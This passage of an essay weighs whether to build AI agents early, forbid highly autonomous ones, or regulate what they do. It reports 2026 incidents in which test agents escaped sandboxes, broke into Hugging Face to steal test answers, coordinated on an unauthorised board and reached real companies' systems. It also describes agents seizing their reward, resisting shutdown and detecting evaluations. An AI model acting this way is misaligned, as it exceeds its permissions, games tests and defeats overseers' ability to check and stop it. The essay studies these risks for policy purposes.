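| They succeed in permanently disempowering humanity | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
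| All four | about 10% | about 0.05% | about 1.9% |

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini believed that language agents lower the first and third probabilities "very substantially" and the second moderately, and they used two sets of numbers to illustrate those reductions. Multiplying the numbers also treats the improvements as independent, although all of them depend heavily on the agent following its written plan. If there is a 30 per cent chance that it does not, and the risk then returns to 10 per cent, the total risk is about 3 per cent, which is 60 times the lowest figure in the table.

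They considered whether the model inside an agent might secretly pursue goals of its own. They thought this unlikely, partly because nothing tells the model that its text is driving an agent. That reason was doubtful even in 2023, since AutoGPT's prompt listed the tools the model could use. Their suggestion that an older, weaker model could grade each plan for danger and block the bad ones is more convincing.

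Their conclusion is also more modest than Mowshowitz's. They accepted that it might be safer to build no agents at all, and recommended only that people who do invest in agents choose language agents over reinforcement learning. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train the models inside language agents, which could bring back the faults that language agents were supposed to avoid.

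A reader commenting on *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape* made another supporting point. OpenAI can stop an agent like AutoGPT by refusing its requests, and the agent could get round this only by taking over OpenAI itself. The first bad accident might therefore frighten governments into acting but not kill everyone. An agent running on a downloaded model has no such off switch, so by the time it alarmed people, it might be too late to stop it.

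This is a good reason to build agents early, but it is partly at odds with building them in the open. If developers publish a scaffold that needs a hosted model, the model's provider can still shut the agents off, but it loses that ability if someone publishes an equally good model.

### How Herd's forecasts turned out

Herd expected an internet full of bots "thinking" and acting for themselves within a year. A reader later asked whether this had happened and answered, "At least not obviously". When Herd reviewed his post after OpenAI's o1 had appeared, he agreed that progress had been slower than he expected and gave two main reasons. People seldom write down all the steps of their thinking, so models had not learned to reason well from ordinary text, and developers had to train them specifically to reason. Agents also had trouble reading web pages until they could process them as images.

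Herd expected the bots too early, but millions of people were using agents every week by the middle of 2026. His forecast about readable reasoning is harder to judge. One of the first readers doubted that models would keep reasoning readably, because it might be more efficient for them to think in a language of their own. Herd came to put more weight on a different advantage, that developers train language models to follow instructions as the user intends. He also saw less work than he had hoped on aligning agents, as distinct from the models inside them.

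Herd writes on his profile page that he would shut down all work on AGI if it were up to him, but that he doesn't see how to get all of humanity to stop. He favours language agents because the other routes to AGI look harder to align. He thinks people can probably align language agents until they are about as competent and autonomous as a human, after which "it gets really dicey", and he puts humanity's chance of long-term survival at around 50 per cent. His case for building them depends largely on there being no workable way to stop everyone.

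### The incidents of 2026

By 2026 agents could do enough damage to test Mowshowitz's prediction that early failures lead to correction. Some of the first mishaps involved OpenClaw, an agent framework that people install on their own computers and connect to their email, files and messaging apps. In February Summer Yue, who worked on alignment at Meta, wrote on X that her OpenClaw agent had started deleting her emails in bulk even though she had told it to check with her before acting. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. She thought the program had dropped her instruction when it condensed its memory. AutoGPT could go wrong in a similar way in 2023, but the worst result was usually a repeated step and a larger bill.

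Malicious add-ons affected more people. OpenClaw users can extend their agents with add-ons from a public directory, where anyone could publish them. Koi Security checked 2,857 of them that month and found 341 that were malicious, most of them designed to steal passwords and other private data. OpenClaw's developers then had VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, check the directory's add-ons, and warned that scanning would not catch everything. The check does not protect people who get their add-ons elsewhere.

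The most serious incident began in July, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. For the test, it had turned off some of the safeguards that its public products have. According to OpenAI (2026), the agents escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They had inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test, which they took from its database. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reported that a later METR investigation found that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, and about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board.

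The harm was small for an attack of that size. The agents also got into four accounts on other online services, but OpenAI found no evidence of wider effects on those services. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent sent destructive commands to the company's cloud systems only as simulations that changed nothing. Hugging Face's security team and the company's own agents detected and stopped the intrusion. They had already started to reconstruct it with open-source models when OpenAI's staff contacted them, which is good evidence that openness helps defenders.

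OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the unreleased research model that had done most of the attacking. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused two weeks of training, put its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold, and started rewriting its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards required for different dangerous abilities. OpenAI said these measures were not simply a reaction to the breach. It had also concluded that Astra, a model it was about to release, might have reached the framework's critical level for cyberattacks. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI would restrict network access during tests, alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, and pause the work automatically if nobody resolved it.

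OpenAI also found that its non-public models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran them with the scaffold and standing instructions of the ordinary ChatGPT product. Mowshowitz hoped that early failures would produce lessons like this one, which developers can apply without waiting for a better model.

Anthropic began reviewing its own tests two days after OpenAI's announcement. Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026) reported that Anthropic checked more than 141,000 records and found three cases in which Claude models had reached the systems of real organisations. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that helped run the tests, had left the connection open.

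*5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) describes the three cases, in which one model got into a live database, another scanned about 9,000 targets, and the third published a malicious software package. *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests* (Horne, 2026) notes that 15 systems had downloaded and run the package before it was removed. Anthropic found no evidence of lasting harm or stolen data. It notified the organisations, two of which had not noticed anything, and suspended all cyber tests that might reach the public internet.

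In a later post, OpenAI disclosed further incidents during tests that outside companies ran on its models. In one, Irregular had again meant to keep the models off the internet, but a configuration error gave them access.

### Whether the warnings worked

These incidents support much of Mowshowitz's prediction. The agents were strong enough to cause alarm and, as far as anyone has found, too weak or too narrowly focused to cause a disaster. Both companies gave up work they wanted to do. OpenAI's disclosure also led Anthropic to find intrusions that two of the victims might never have discovered.

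But OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that agents had gained administrator-level access to part of the company's own cloud systems. According to The Stack's *OpenAI released the full Hugging Face report*, OpenAI teams observed misaligned agent activity in late May and failed to raise the alarm. The public announcement came about eight weeks later, on 21 July. At METR's faster rate of progress, the tasks that agents can complete become about 40 per cent longer in that time. The large corrections came only after an attack on another company.

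Anthropic's first correction was also narrow. It suspended only the cyber tests that could reach the internet, although it began a broader review of its testing procedures. It had searched only records from cyber tests, so it could have missed similar behaviour in other work.

Mowshowitz also made a less encouraging prediction about the companies. He expected testers to find that a model of GPT-5's class had abilities that everyone had previously agreed should prevent its release. The developers would then announce safeguards, loosen their standards and release the model anyway. OpenAI began to rewrite its framework just as its models were reaching the framework's critical levels, and it has since released Astra. That matches the outline of his prediction, but the new rules may be stricter than the old ones, and a safeguard that works is a legitimate reason to release a model. Whether OpenAI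 loosened its standards depends on whether it would have released Astra under the old rules.

The incidents counted more strongly against the argument about plain English. OpenAI's agents had a goal that people could read, and they pursued it by stealing the answers. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, that the agent had not gone rogue but had done what it was asked to do, by cheating. This closely resembles what the program that flipped the Lego brick did. The models probably knew enough to recognise that breaking into a company is not a proper way to pass a test, but knowing what people want did not make the agents act accordingly.

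Readable records were still useful afterwards. Anthropic found its three cases by searching transcripts, and investigators could study the messages OpenAI's agents had sent one another. But problems go unnoticed until a person or program reads the records, and 1,200 agents write far more than a safety team can follow.

### Objections and replies

Building agents in public also makes agents better. Mowshowitz expected the tinkerers to improve their memory, focus and planning, and Herd called the ease of turning models into agents "terrible news for capabilities". The usual reply is that somebody would have made the same improvements in private, where nobody else could learn from the failures. This is plausible for scaffolds, which take little work to write. It is less convincing for frontier models, because only a few companies can train them, and those companies now train them to act as agents.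 Without a market for agents, the models would probably have improved more slowly at long tasks, so the overhang would have been smaller than the formula implies and waiting would have been less dangerous.

People may also draw the wrong lesson from weak agents. One early reader of *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape* wrote that AutoGPT had made them less worried about GPT-4 and its successors, because ChaosGPT had only meandered around its goal of killing everyone. The reader took this as some evidence that the whole approach would not work. Mowshowitz answered that people have to extrapolate, and that agents would soon be much better than they were in April 2023. That is sound advice, but his plan relies on failures to persuade people who do not extrapolate, and harmless failures may reassure them instead.

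Frequent incidents can also come to seem normal. In its first statement about Hugging Face, OpenAI called the incident unprecedented but said it expected such incidents to become more common. If an intrusion with little harm happens every month, the tenth may get less attention than the first, even if the agents behind it are much more capable. Businesses show little sign of this so far. Fewer of them were willing in August than in July to let agents change live systems without human review, but two months is too short a time for people to get used to such incidents.

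The speed of agents is a further difficulty for Mowshowitz's plan, which requires people to notice a failure, understand it and fix its cause before the next one. *Thoughts on slowing the fuck down* (Willison, 2026) quotes Mario Zechner, who wrote the agent framework that OpenClaw uses. Zechner argues that agents' mistakes accumulate much faster than a human programmer's, because a person can introduce only so many in a day and a group of agents has no such limit. Automatic alerts and pauses like those OpenAI promised are a sensible response, because they do not depend on a person reading everything in time.

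A warning helps only if someone who hears it can act on it. Most optimistic accounts omit this objection, which I expect to outlast the others.

OpenAI and Anthropic could suspend their own tests within days because they controlled the models, the scaffolds and the servers. Nobody has that control over every copy of OpenClaw. Its developers can scan one directory and publish a safer version, but they cannot make anyone install it. A company may also have strong commercial reasons to ignore a warning. Supporters of building early can reply that incidents create the political will to give somebody the power to intervene. That would shift part of the responsibility from engineers to legislators, who usually need much longer than eight weeks to act.

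### What would confirm or refute the position

The argument as a whole is hard to test, because nobody can observe a world in which people waited to build agents, and a few years without a catastrophe could be luck. Its steps are easier to check. If early failures lead people to fix problems, the harm from the worst incidents should stay roughly level as agents become more capable. The time between the first sign of a problem and its fix should also shrink, and a failure that one company has disclosed should become rare at the others.

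The position would be hard to defend if harm grew along with capability, if companies kept discovering the same kinds of failure months late, or if they quietly lifted their restrictions when competition increased. A single irreversible accident with no smaller ones before it would refute the central claim, because Mowshowitz's plan depends on getting a warning first.

Checking any of this requires records that the companies do not fully control, and the 2026 evidence comes largely from their own disclosures. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which covered the Hugging Face case, three people spent a total of six days at OpenAI and concentrated on a single week in July. The public still learned from their review that hundreds of agents had taken part, when earlier accounts had suggested one or two. A standing register of incidents,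 listing the date of the first warning, the harm and the date of each correction, would let outsiders see whether the time between warning and correction is getting shorter.

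## The argument for forbidding highly autonomous agents

Mowshowitz's plan works only if the early failures are small and somebody acts on them in time. Several groups of researchers consider this too risky for the most autonomous agents, and want developers or governments to rule them out in advance. They disagree on how to identify those agents. One group would go by the code an agent may run, another by how far ahead it plans, and others by the number of steps it takes alone or by a measurement made inside its model.

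### Ceding control

The simplest proposal is that nobody should build agents that take all control from the user. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, four Hugging Face researchers (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argue for this on the grounds that the risks to people grow with the control a user cedes. They sort systems into five levels of autonomy.

| Level | What the model decides | What people still decide |
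|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about the program's course | Everything |
| Router | Which of several paths the program takes | How each path works |
| Tool call | Which tool to run, and with what inputs | Which tools the program calls on |
| Multi-step agent | What to do next and whether to continue | Which tools exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Nothing |

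AutoGPT's loop is on the fourth level because the model chooses each step but can use only tools people have written. It moves up to the fifth if one of those tools lets it write and run a program. Mitchell and colleagues define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and execute its own code "beyond predefined constraints". They draw the line there because, on the lower levels, the developer controls all the code an agent can use and can, for instance, block it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes new code can open a route the developer never thought to block.

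They reached this view by reviewing product descriptions, industry surveys, news articles and research, and asking how greater autonomy affects each of 14 values. They judged that it raises the risk for nine of them, including safety, security and privacy. For the other five, such as efficiency, it could help or harm. An agent connected to a bank account can save its owner time, but it can also empty the account. They found no clear benefit in full autonomy. As a warning, they cited a false alarm in 1980, when computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America and people found the error by comparing separate warning systems.

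The catalogue is careful, but nobody has counted how often these harms occur at each level. The missile case is a strong reason to keep people in charge of irreversible decisions, but it is less relevant to an agent that sorts files. The definition is also hard to apply. The sample code for the top level creates a program at the user's request and runs it, as any programming agent does, including Codex. The phrase about predefined constraints would presumably exempt an agent confined to a sandbox. But OpenAI's agents escaped from a sandbox in July 2026, and an inspector applying this rule could have approved them the day before.

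### Agents that nobody can test safely

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, *Science*, April 2024) makes the stricter proposal that governments forbid developers from building sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents" and strictly control the resources needed to build them. Such an agent is an algorithm designed to make plans and to prefer those it expects to serve a given goal better over a long period.

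Michael Cohen, a researcher at Berkeley, explained the danger on the Center for AI Policy Podcast later that year. A very capable agent trained by reinforcement learning might get more reward by seizing control of the system that issues the reward than by doing its task. Once it had that control, it could gain more only by making interruptions less likely, and the most obvious source of interruptions would be the people able to switch it off.

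The argument needs several assumptions. The agent must understand the world at least as well as people do, and must be willing to gather information when the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. It must not rule out in advance that tampering with its reward would benefit it, and it must be able to experiment with this without giving up too much. A successful takeover must also be possible. Cohen does not claim that every intelligent agent would behave this way. Many people, for example, would refuse to enter a machine that gave them endless pleasant experiences, and he admits that nobody understands the brain well enough to say why.

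Ordinary safety tests would not settle whether a particular agent was dangerous. To find out whether it would escape, testers would have to give it a real opportunity, which it might take. A fake opportunity works only if the agent believes it is real. Suppose there is a probability p that the agent would escape if it could, and a probability r that a dangerous agent recognises the test and behaves well. If it passes, the probability that it is dangerous is

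p·r / (p·r + 1 − p)

Suppose p, the chance that an agent is dangerous, is 10 per cent before testing. If a dangerous agent would never recognise the test, an agent that passes is certainly safe. If it would recognise the test half the time, a pass lowers the risk only to about 5 per cent. If it would always recognise the test, the risk stays at 10 per cent, even after a hundred more passes. Cohen warned that researchers could publish hundreds of papers showing that such tests work, and none would be relevant to the first agent that recognises it is being tested.

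This worry has become less hypothetical. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which models detected that they were being evaluated and changed their behaviour. Testing can still catch agents that don't notice they are being tested, and the 2026 incidents were discovered because companies were running tests. A ban based on this argument therefore makes most sense for agents much more capable than those the tests have caught so far.

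Cohen would exempt systems that purely imitate people, because a perfect imitation of someone writing an essay produces only what that person could have written. In 2024 he described chatbots as hybrids that owed most of their strength to imitation. Developers have since made more use of reinforcement learning, so the exemption would probably cover fewer of the leading models today. He also thinks developers could safely build an agent that works in a sealed room and pursues only the reward it receives before the door opens. Such an agent could be highly intelligent and still have no reason to influence anything outside.

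He accepts that the ban would cover some harmless agents. He thinks that better research could narrow the ban over time, but that governments cannot wait until someone finds an exact boundary.

### Compute, steps and sliders

A law needs something an inspector can measure. Cohen suggested training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, though he called it crude and was unsure whether the threshold should have twenty-something or thirty-something zeros. Cohen and colleagues also proposed mandatory reporting and controls on production.

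The usual estimate of training compute is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of tokens it learns from. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and learned from 15 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.6 × 10^25 operations. This exceeds 10^25, the threshold above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities. Exceeding the threshold brings extra duties, such as technical documentation, but does not make the model illegal.

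In *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025), Takayuki Osogami, a researcher at IBM in Tokyo, argues that this measure misses the agents that matter most, because much of an agent's reasoning ability comes from computation done after training, when it searches through possible plans. A modest model with a good search method could therefore stay under the threshold and still plan well.

Counting the later computation as well would not solve the problem. Several people might run copies of the same agent without knowing about each other, and an agent can store the results of one search and reuse them in another. It can also learn from a successful search and then reach the same plan next time with hardly any computation.

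Osogami would instead limit the number of actions an agent may take in a row without human supervision. The regulator would allow sequences of T actions if there were good evidence that every sequence of T − 1 actions carries very little risk of catastrophe. A developer would submit a list of the permitted actions, the proposed limit and the safety record of shorter sequences. The agent would count its own actions and, at the limit, either stop or continue under careful human supervision.

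Under this rule, an agent's autonomy would grow very slowly. If the regulator allowed one more action after every month without trouble, a limit of 50 actions would take 79 years to reach 1,000. Limiting the number of actions is only the simplest version of Osogami's rule, and he says the rule is meant to slow agents down.

Deciding what counts as one action is a harder problem, because a single command can start a program that sends 10,000 emails. Osogami leaves the definition largely to developers, subject to review, but they would have good reason to define each action as broadly as possible. A safe record is also weaker evidence than it seems, because an agent could behave well for T − 1 steps so that it can do harm on the next. He would count the combined actions of agents that work together, but he has no solution for agents that end up cooperating by chance.

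Two Harvard researchers would measure agency inside the model itself. Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, divide agency into three parts:

- Preference rigidity: how consistently the system keeps the same preferences from one task to the next.
- Independent operation: how far it proceeds on its own assumptions, without asking a person.
- Goal persistence: how long it keeps pursuing a goal when its first attempts fail.

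While a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, h. A "probe" is a simple formula, fitted to examples, that turns h into a score for one of the three properties. Replacing h with h + αv, where v is a suitable list of numbers and α is a multiplier, should raise or lower the score. The user would control this with a slider running from −1 to 1. Other researchers had already built such sliders for a chatbot's assumptions about its user's age, gender, education and social status.

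Regulators could then set a maximum level of agency for each use and a ceiling for all agents, and insurers could charge more for agents that measure higher. Boddy and Joseph expect a deceptive model to have more trouble faking its internal numbers than its answers. But they report no experiment on agency, and they say the method needs testing on different agents and in different fields.

Even a perfect probe of a model's internals would miss part of an agent's independence, because some of it depends on settings outside the model. When an AutoGPT user switched on continuous mode, for example, the agent became much more independent although GPT-4 itself had not changed. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model could also leave out the sliders.

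### An AI that only predicts

A prohibition is easier to accept if people can have most of the benefits without the agents. Yoshua Bengio, a founder of modern AI and a co-author of the proposal in *Science*, has been working on such an alternative. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that a dangerous agent needs three things: intelligence, the ability to act in the world, and goals of its own. Someone with locked-in syndrome, for example, may be highly intelligent but cannot act. They think that removing any one of the three would remove most of the risk of losing control.

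Their "Scientist AI" would be intelligent but have no goals, and would only estimate probabilities. One component generates theories that could explain the data, and the other uses them to calculate how likely an answer is. If a forum post claims that a bridge is closed, the system records only that someone made the claim. It then estimates how likely the bridge is to be closed, allowing for mistakes and lies. A chatbot trained to continue such posts might also learn to imitate the liars.

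A Scientist AI could help with research by suggesting which experiment would reduce uncertainty the most, and people would carry it out. It could also check the actions that other AIs propose. Bengio and colleagues wanted no superintelligent agents until someone knows how to make them safe by design, though they did not draft a ban. They invoked the precautionary principle, under which people avoid risking very severe outcomes when the likelihood is unknown.

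Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to build the system, with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026). The main result so far is a mathematical argument that Bengio and colleagues published in July 2026. The argument depends on training never rewarding the system for what happens after it gives an answer. A system trained this way has no incentive to say things that change the world in its favour.

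They prove that, under stated assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. Roughly, a disaster would require many wrong answers that all understate the same danger. If it took 20 particular errors, each with a one in ten chance, the probability of all 20 would be one in 10^20. That figure holds only if the errors are unrelated, but a single flaw in training could cause them all. The rule about rewards is meant to remove the most likely common cause.

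The proof concerns an incomplete design. Bengio and colleagues list the requirements for the step that separates claims from facts, but give no finished algorithm for it. The guarantee is also relative to the training data, so the system could overlook a hazard if the data contain no evidence of it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, with experiments to test them still to come.

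### What each proposal would cover

The proposals differ as much in who would enforce them as in where they draw the line.

| Proposal | What it would rule out | How it measures the line | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitchell and colleagues | Agents that write and run code beyond set constraints | Level of autonomy | Mainly developers; no authority named |
| Cohen and colleagues | Sufficiently capable long-term planning agents | Resources used in training | Regulators, with mandatory reporting |
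| Bengio and colleagues | Superintelligent agents without proof of safety | Intelligence, ability to act and goals; no numerical limit | Governments, through laws and treaties |
| Osogami | Long runs of actions without a person | Number of consecutive actions | A regulator that reviews each type of agent |
| Boddy and Joseph | Agency above a ceiling | Probes inside the model | Regulators and insurers |

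None of the proposals was written with all three of the following agents in mind, so some of these verdicts are matters of interpretation.

| Proposal | AutoGPT in 2023 | OpenClaw | A frontier laboratory's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitchell and colleagues | Only if it ran its own code without approval | Depends on the permissions its user grants | Yes, unless its sandbox counts as a constraint |
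| Cohen and colleagues | No, its model was too weak | Depends on the model its user connects | The most likely target |
| Bengio and colleagues | No, for the same reason | Not with today's models | Yes, if it becomes superintelligent |
| Osogami | Yes, in a long enough run in continuous mode | Yes, if it exceeds its limit | Yes, if it exceeds its limit |
| Boddy and Joseph | Only OpenAI could have measured it | Depends on access to the model's internal numbers | Yes, if it exceeds the ceiling |

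OpenClaw is the most difficult case for legislators. Its developers publish a scaffold, and the user chooses the model, the tools and how often to approve the agent's actions. The same download could be a harmless assistant on one computer and a prohibited agent on another. The developers do not know which models people will connect, and a model's provider may see only a stream of requests. Only the user has the complete agent, and users are harder to inspect than developers or model providers.

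A frontier laboratory is much easier to regulate than a hobbyist because it controls every part of its agents. Regulators could apply all five proposals to a laboratory in some form, but whether they could apply them to a hobbyist depends on which model the hobbyist can get.

### A permitted tool and a short loop

The most difficult objection to all of this is that people can turn a permitted tool into a forbidden agent. Even a program that only estimates probabilities can choose actions if someone puts it in a loop:

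```
repeat:
    for each action on the list:
        score = predictor("the goal is met by Friday", given history + action)

    best    = the action with the highest score
    result  = run(best)
    history = history + best + result
```

Suppose a baker needs 100 kilograms of flour by Friday. The predictor estimates a 10 per cent chance of success if the scaffold waits, 70 per cent if it emails the usual supplier, and 95 per cent if it orders from a new website with the baker's card. The scaffold orders from the website because that option has the highest estimate. The predictor gave only honest estimates and has no goal of its own. The baker supplied the goal, and the scaffold supplied the ability to act.

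Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that someone could repeatedly ask a Scientist AI what an agent would do, carry out the answers and feed back the results. Their later proof does not rule this out. LawZero's design puts any agency the system needs in separate code that people can inspect, and LawZero says it is currently researching agentic extensions. If Gwern is right about the money to be made from agents, many other people will also want to write such a loop, perhaps with less care.

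Supporters of a prohibition could limit the tool's capability. A narrow system that models only proteins would be of little use for hacking, however often a loop called it. Cohen's threshold similarly keeps general models below the level at which planning becomes dangerous. But a Scientist AI is supposed to be a highly capable general system. A law that kept it weak would remove the benefits that were meant to make the ban acceptable, but without that limit, someone could run it in a loop to create an agent that plans very well.

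If developers never reward a predictor for its effects on the world, it should have no hidden goals, so an agent built around it would pursue only the goal its user typed. Limiting training in this way would be an improvement on the agent in Cohen's argument, which seizes control of its own reward, but it would not stop a user like the one who created ChaosGPT from typing a harmful goal.

It may not fully protect well-meaning users either. Bengio and colleagues concede that asking for plans could bring back dangerous intermediate goals, even without a reward. If the baker's list included "order the flour and disable the cancel button", that action might score 96 per cent because the baker could no longer change the order. The loop would choose it even though it had no goal of resisting the baker.

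The remaining technical option is to limit access by putting a check between the predictor and its user. In Bengio and colleagues' design, the system estimates the probability of harm if it answers and if it doesn't. It converts both probabilities into log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and withholds the answer if answering raises the log-odds by more than a set threshold. If answering would raise the risk from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, the log-odds would rise by about 2.3, so a system with a threshold of 1 would withhold the answer.

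A check on single answers has to be very strict when an agent runs in a loop that generates hundreds of them. If each of 200 actions carries an independent 0.1 per cent risk of serious harm, the chance of at least one serious harm is about 18 per cent. To keep the total risk below 1 per cent, the risk of each action would have to stay below about 0.005 per cent. The check could take earlier actions into account, but someone could hide part of that history by spreading a plan over several accounts.

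All these checks also need someone to keep them running. A provider can do this for a hosted model, but a person who has downloaded the predictor can delete them. Bengio and colleagues accept that technical measures alone cannot deal with deliberate misuse, and also call for legislation, regulation and treaties. A legislature could make it a crime to run a powerful predictor in an unguarded loop, but the law would be hard to enforce because people can build the loop at home with half a dozen lines of code.

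A prohibition would still have some use despite this objection. A law that forbids agents but puts no limits on models would mostly restrain companies, which have reputations and assets to lose. How far limits on models would restrain everyone else is a separate, practical question.

### Rivals who do not hold back

Opponents of a ban often say that it would hand the field to less careful developers. Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026) gives the American version of this argument, that any move to slow US companies risks giving China an advantage.

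The advocates largely accept this description of the incentives. Bengio and colleagues compare the race to the Cuban Missile Crisis, in which both sides risked a war that everyone would have lost, and say that only global coordination can end such a contest. A table with invented numbers for each outcome's value to one country shows why one side is reluctant to stop alone.

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
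|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 1 |
| Build | 4 | 2 |

Building earns a country one point more than holding back, whatever its rival does. Both countries therefore build and get 2 points each, although both would prefer the 3 they would each get if both held back.

Bengio and colleagues hope that a safe alternative, which they call Scientist AI, would make an agreement easier, because countries could get many of AI's benefits without the agents. If a Scientist AI added 1.5 points for a country that held back, holding back would be worth 4.5 or 2.5, compared with 4 or 2 for building, so it would be the better choice even without a treaty.

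This works only if the country that builds agents cannot get the same bonus, but it could also gain the 1.5 points by using a Scientist AI alongside its agents or inside them. Building agents would then again be worth one point more. The alternative reduces what a country gives up by not building agents, which could help negotiators, but the country would still have a reason to cheat.

Cohen's answer relies more on enforcement. He told the Center for AI Policy Podcast that the United States could restrict other countries' access to the necessary hardware, or sign treaties with them and verify that they comply. If a full ban was not politically feasible, he suggested starting with export controls and more openness about companies' safety tests.

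Osogami notes that the United States and China agreed not to give AI systems control over nuclear weapons. The agreement doesn't keep either country from selling a product it wants to sell, so it is weak evidence that they would give up agents that earn billions. But it does show that rivals can agree on particular things an AI should never do.

The objection also assumes that the developers who would stop are the careful ones. The incidents of 2026 happened at two of the leading American companies, and Bengio wrote in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026) that some of the agents' actions would have been crimes if a human had taken them. In October he published an open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), to researchers he had trained and others who had built on his work. The competitive objection applies to their leaving as well,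 because the companies might carry on with less cautious staff. His advice makes more sense if the departures slow the companies down or persuade governments to intervene.

In 2026 advocates were still asking for binding limits. BNN Bloomberg's *‘We’re losing control,’ Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns* (2026) reported that Bengio called in September for guardrails similar to nuclear arms controls. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, has proposed about a decade of slower and more transparent development, which he calls the least bad plan he knows of. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that he expects AI to transform the world even under this slowdown, with economic output potentially doubling every year. When he presented the plan, his median estimate for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028, so governments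 would have to reach an agreement well before then.

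## The argument for regulating what agents do instead of who builds them

People who doubt that any law could stop a hobbyist from writing a short loop of code to run an agent can still want strict rules on what agents do. To do anything of consequence, an agent has to use services that other people run, such as email, a shop's website or a bank's payment system. It also has an owner, whom a court can fine or imprison. Governments treat home-made cars in a similar way. A person may build one in a garage, but needs a number plate, a licence and insurance to drive it on a public road.

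### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) describe what the equivalent of a number plate for agents might be. They argue that regulators, and businesses that deal with agents, often cannot tell who is using an agent, where, how or for what. Tests before release don't supply this information, because users later connect the same model to new tools and scaffolds. The paper assesses three remedies: agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs.

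An agent identifier is a label on a message or request that shows the recipient that an agent sent it. In a request to a website, it could be one line in the header, the technical information that browsers already send with every request. The label might show only that an agent is involved, or it might also point to a particular agent and its "agent card", which could list the agent's goal and permissions, the results of safety tests on its model, and the people responsible for it. If victims reported an agent for running a financial scam, a regulator could use the identifier to find the card and ask the company operating the agent to shut it down.

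Real-time monitoring automatically checks an agent's actions as they happen. It works best for clear rules, such as a spending limit or a list of forbidden tools. The company running the agent could pause an unusually large payment until the user confirms it, as banks do when they suspect fraud. It could also watch many agents together, because one agent that quickly moves its owner's investments is probably harmless, but a vast number doing so at once might crash a market.

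Activity logs record what went into an agent and what came out, so investigators can trace the cause of a problem. Some harms show up only in these logs. For instance, an agent that hires staff may have a bias that nobody could detect from a single decision. An agent's log may have to outlast the agent, because the owner can start another one with the same memory.

The obvious drawback is the risk to privacy. If an agent handles someone's letters, purchases and medical appointments, its log records much of that person's private life. Chan and colleagues warn that governments or companies could use such logs for surveillance, and suggest collecting more data only where the activity is riskier. They don't ask for any of the three measures to become law immediately, and want more research first on how to limit the harm.

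### Agents on a user's own machine

All three measures are easiest when a company runs the agent, or at least its model, as a service, because that company already sees everything that goes in and out. If someone runs a downloaded model at home, no such company exists, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious person could do this to avoid detection. They suggest two substitutes.

A cloud company that rents out computers could notice a customer running a very large number of agents and ask for proof of identifiers or logs, but this would miss a single agent on a laptop. The website or service that an agent wants to use could also check. A bank, for example, could refuse any agent without an identifier from a source it trusts, wherever the agent was running.

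An agent could get around the bank's rule by using the website as a person would, clicking buttons and filling in forms. Services could add tests to distinguish people from software, or identity checks for risky transactions, but a capable agent might pass the tests or present stolen documents. Chan and colleagues expect many users to prefer the official connection anyway because it is more convenient, which is a reasonable expectation for users who have nothing to hide.

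If services admitted only agents from a few certified companies, everyone else would have to use those companies' agents, even if the companies treated customers badly. To avoid this, the paper suggests that an independent body issue free identifiers, much as the nonprofit Let's Encrypt gives websites free certificates for encrypted connections. But a Let's Encrypt certificate confirms only that someone controls a web address, so swindlers can get one too. An agent identifier that was as easy to get would help a shop recognise the agent but reveal little about its owner's intentions.

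### China's warnings and subsidies

China tried a version of this approach in March 2026, when OpenClaw was spreading quickly there. The Tom's Hardware article *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* describes measures milder than its headline suggests. The central government warned state enterprises and agencies not to install the program on office computers. The central bank called for a "proactive yet prudent" approach to AI in finance. A national database of software vulnerabilities published guidelines telling users to install only the official version, grant it as few permissions as possible and leave its logging on.

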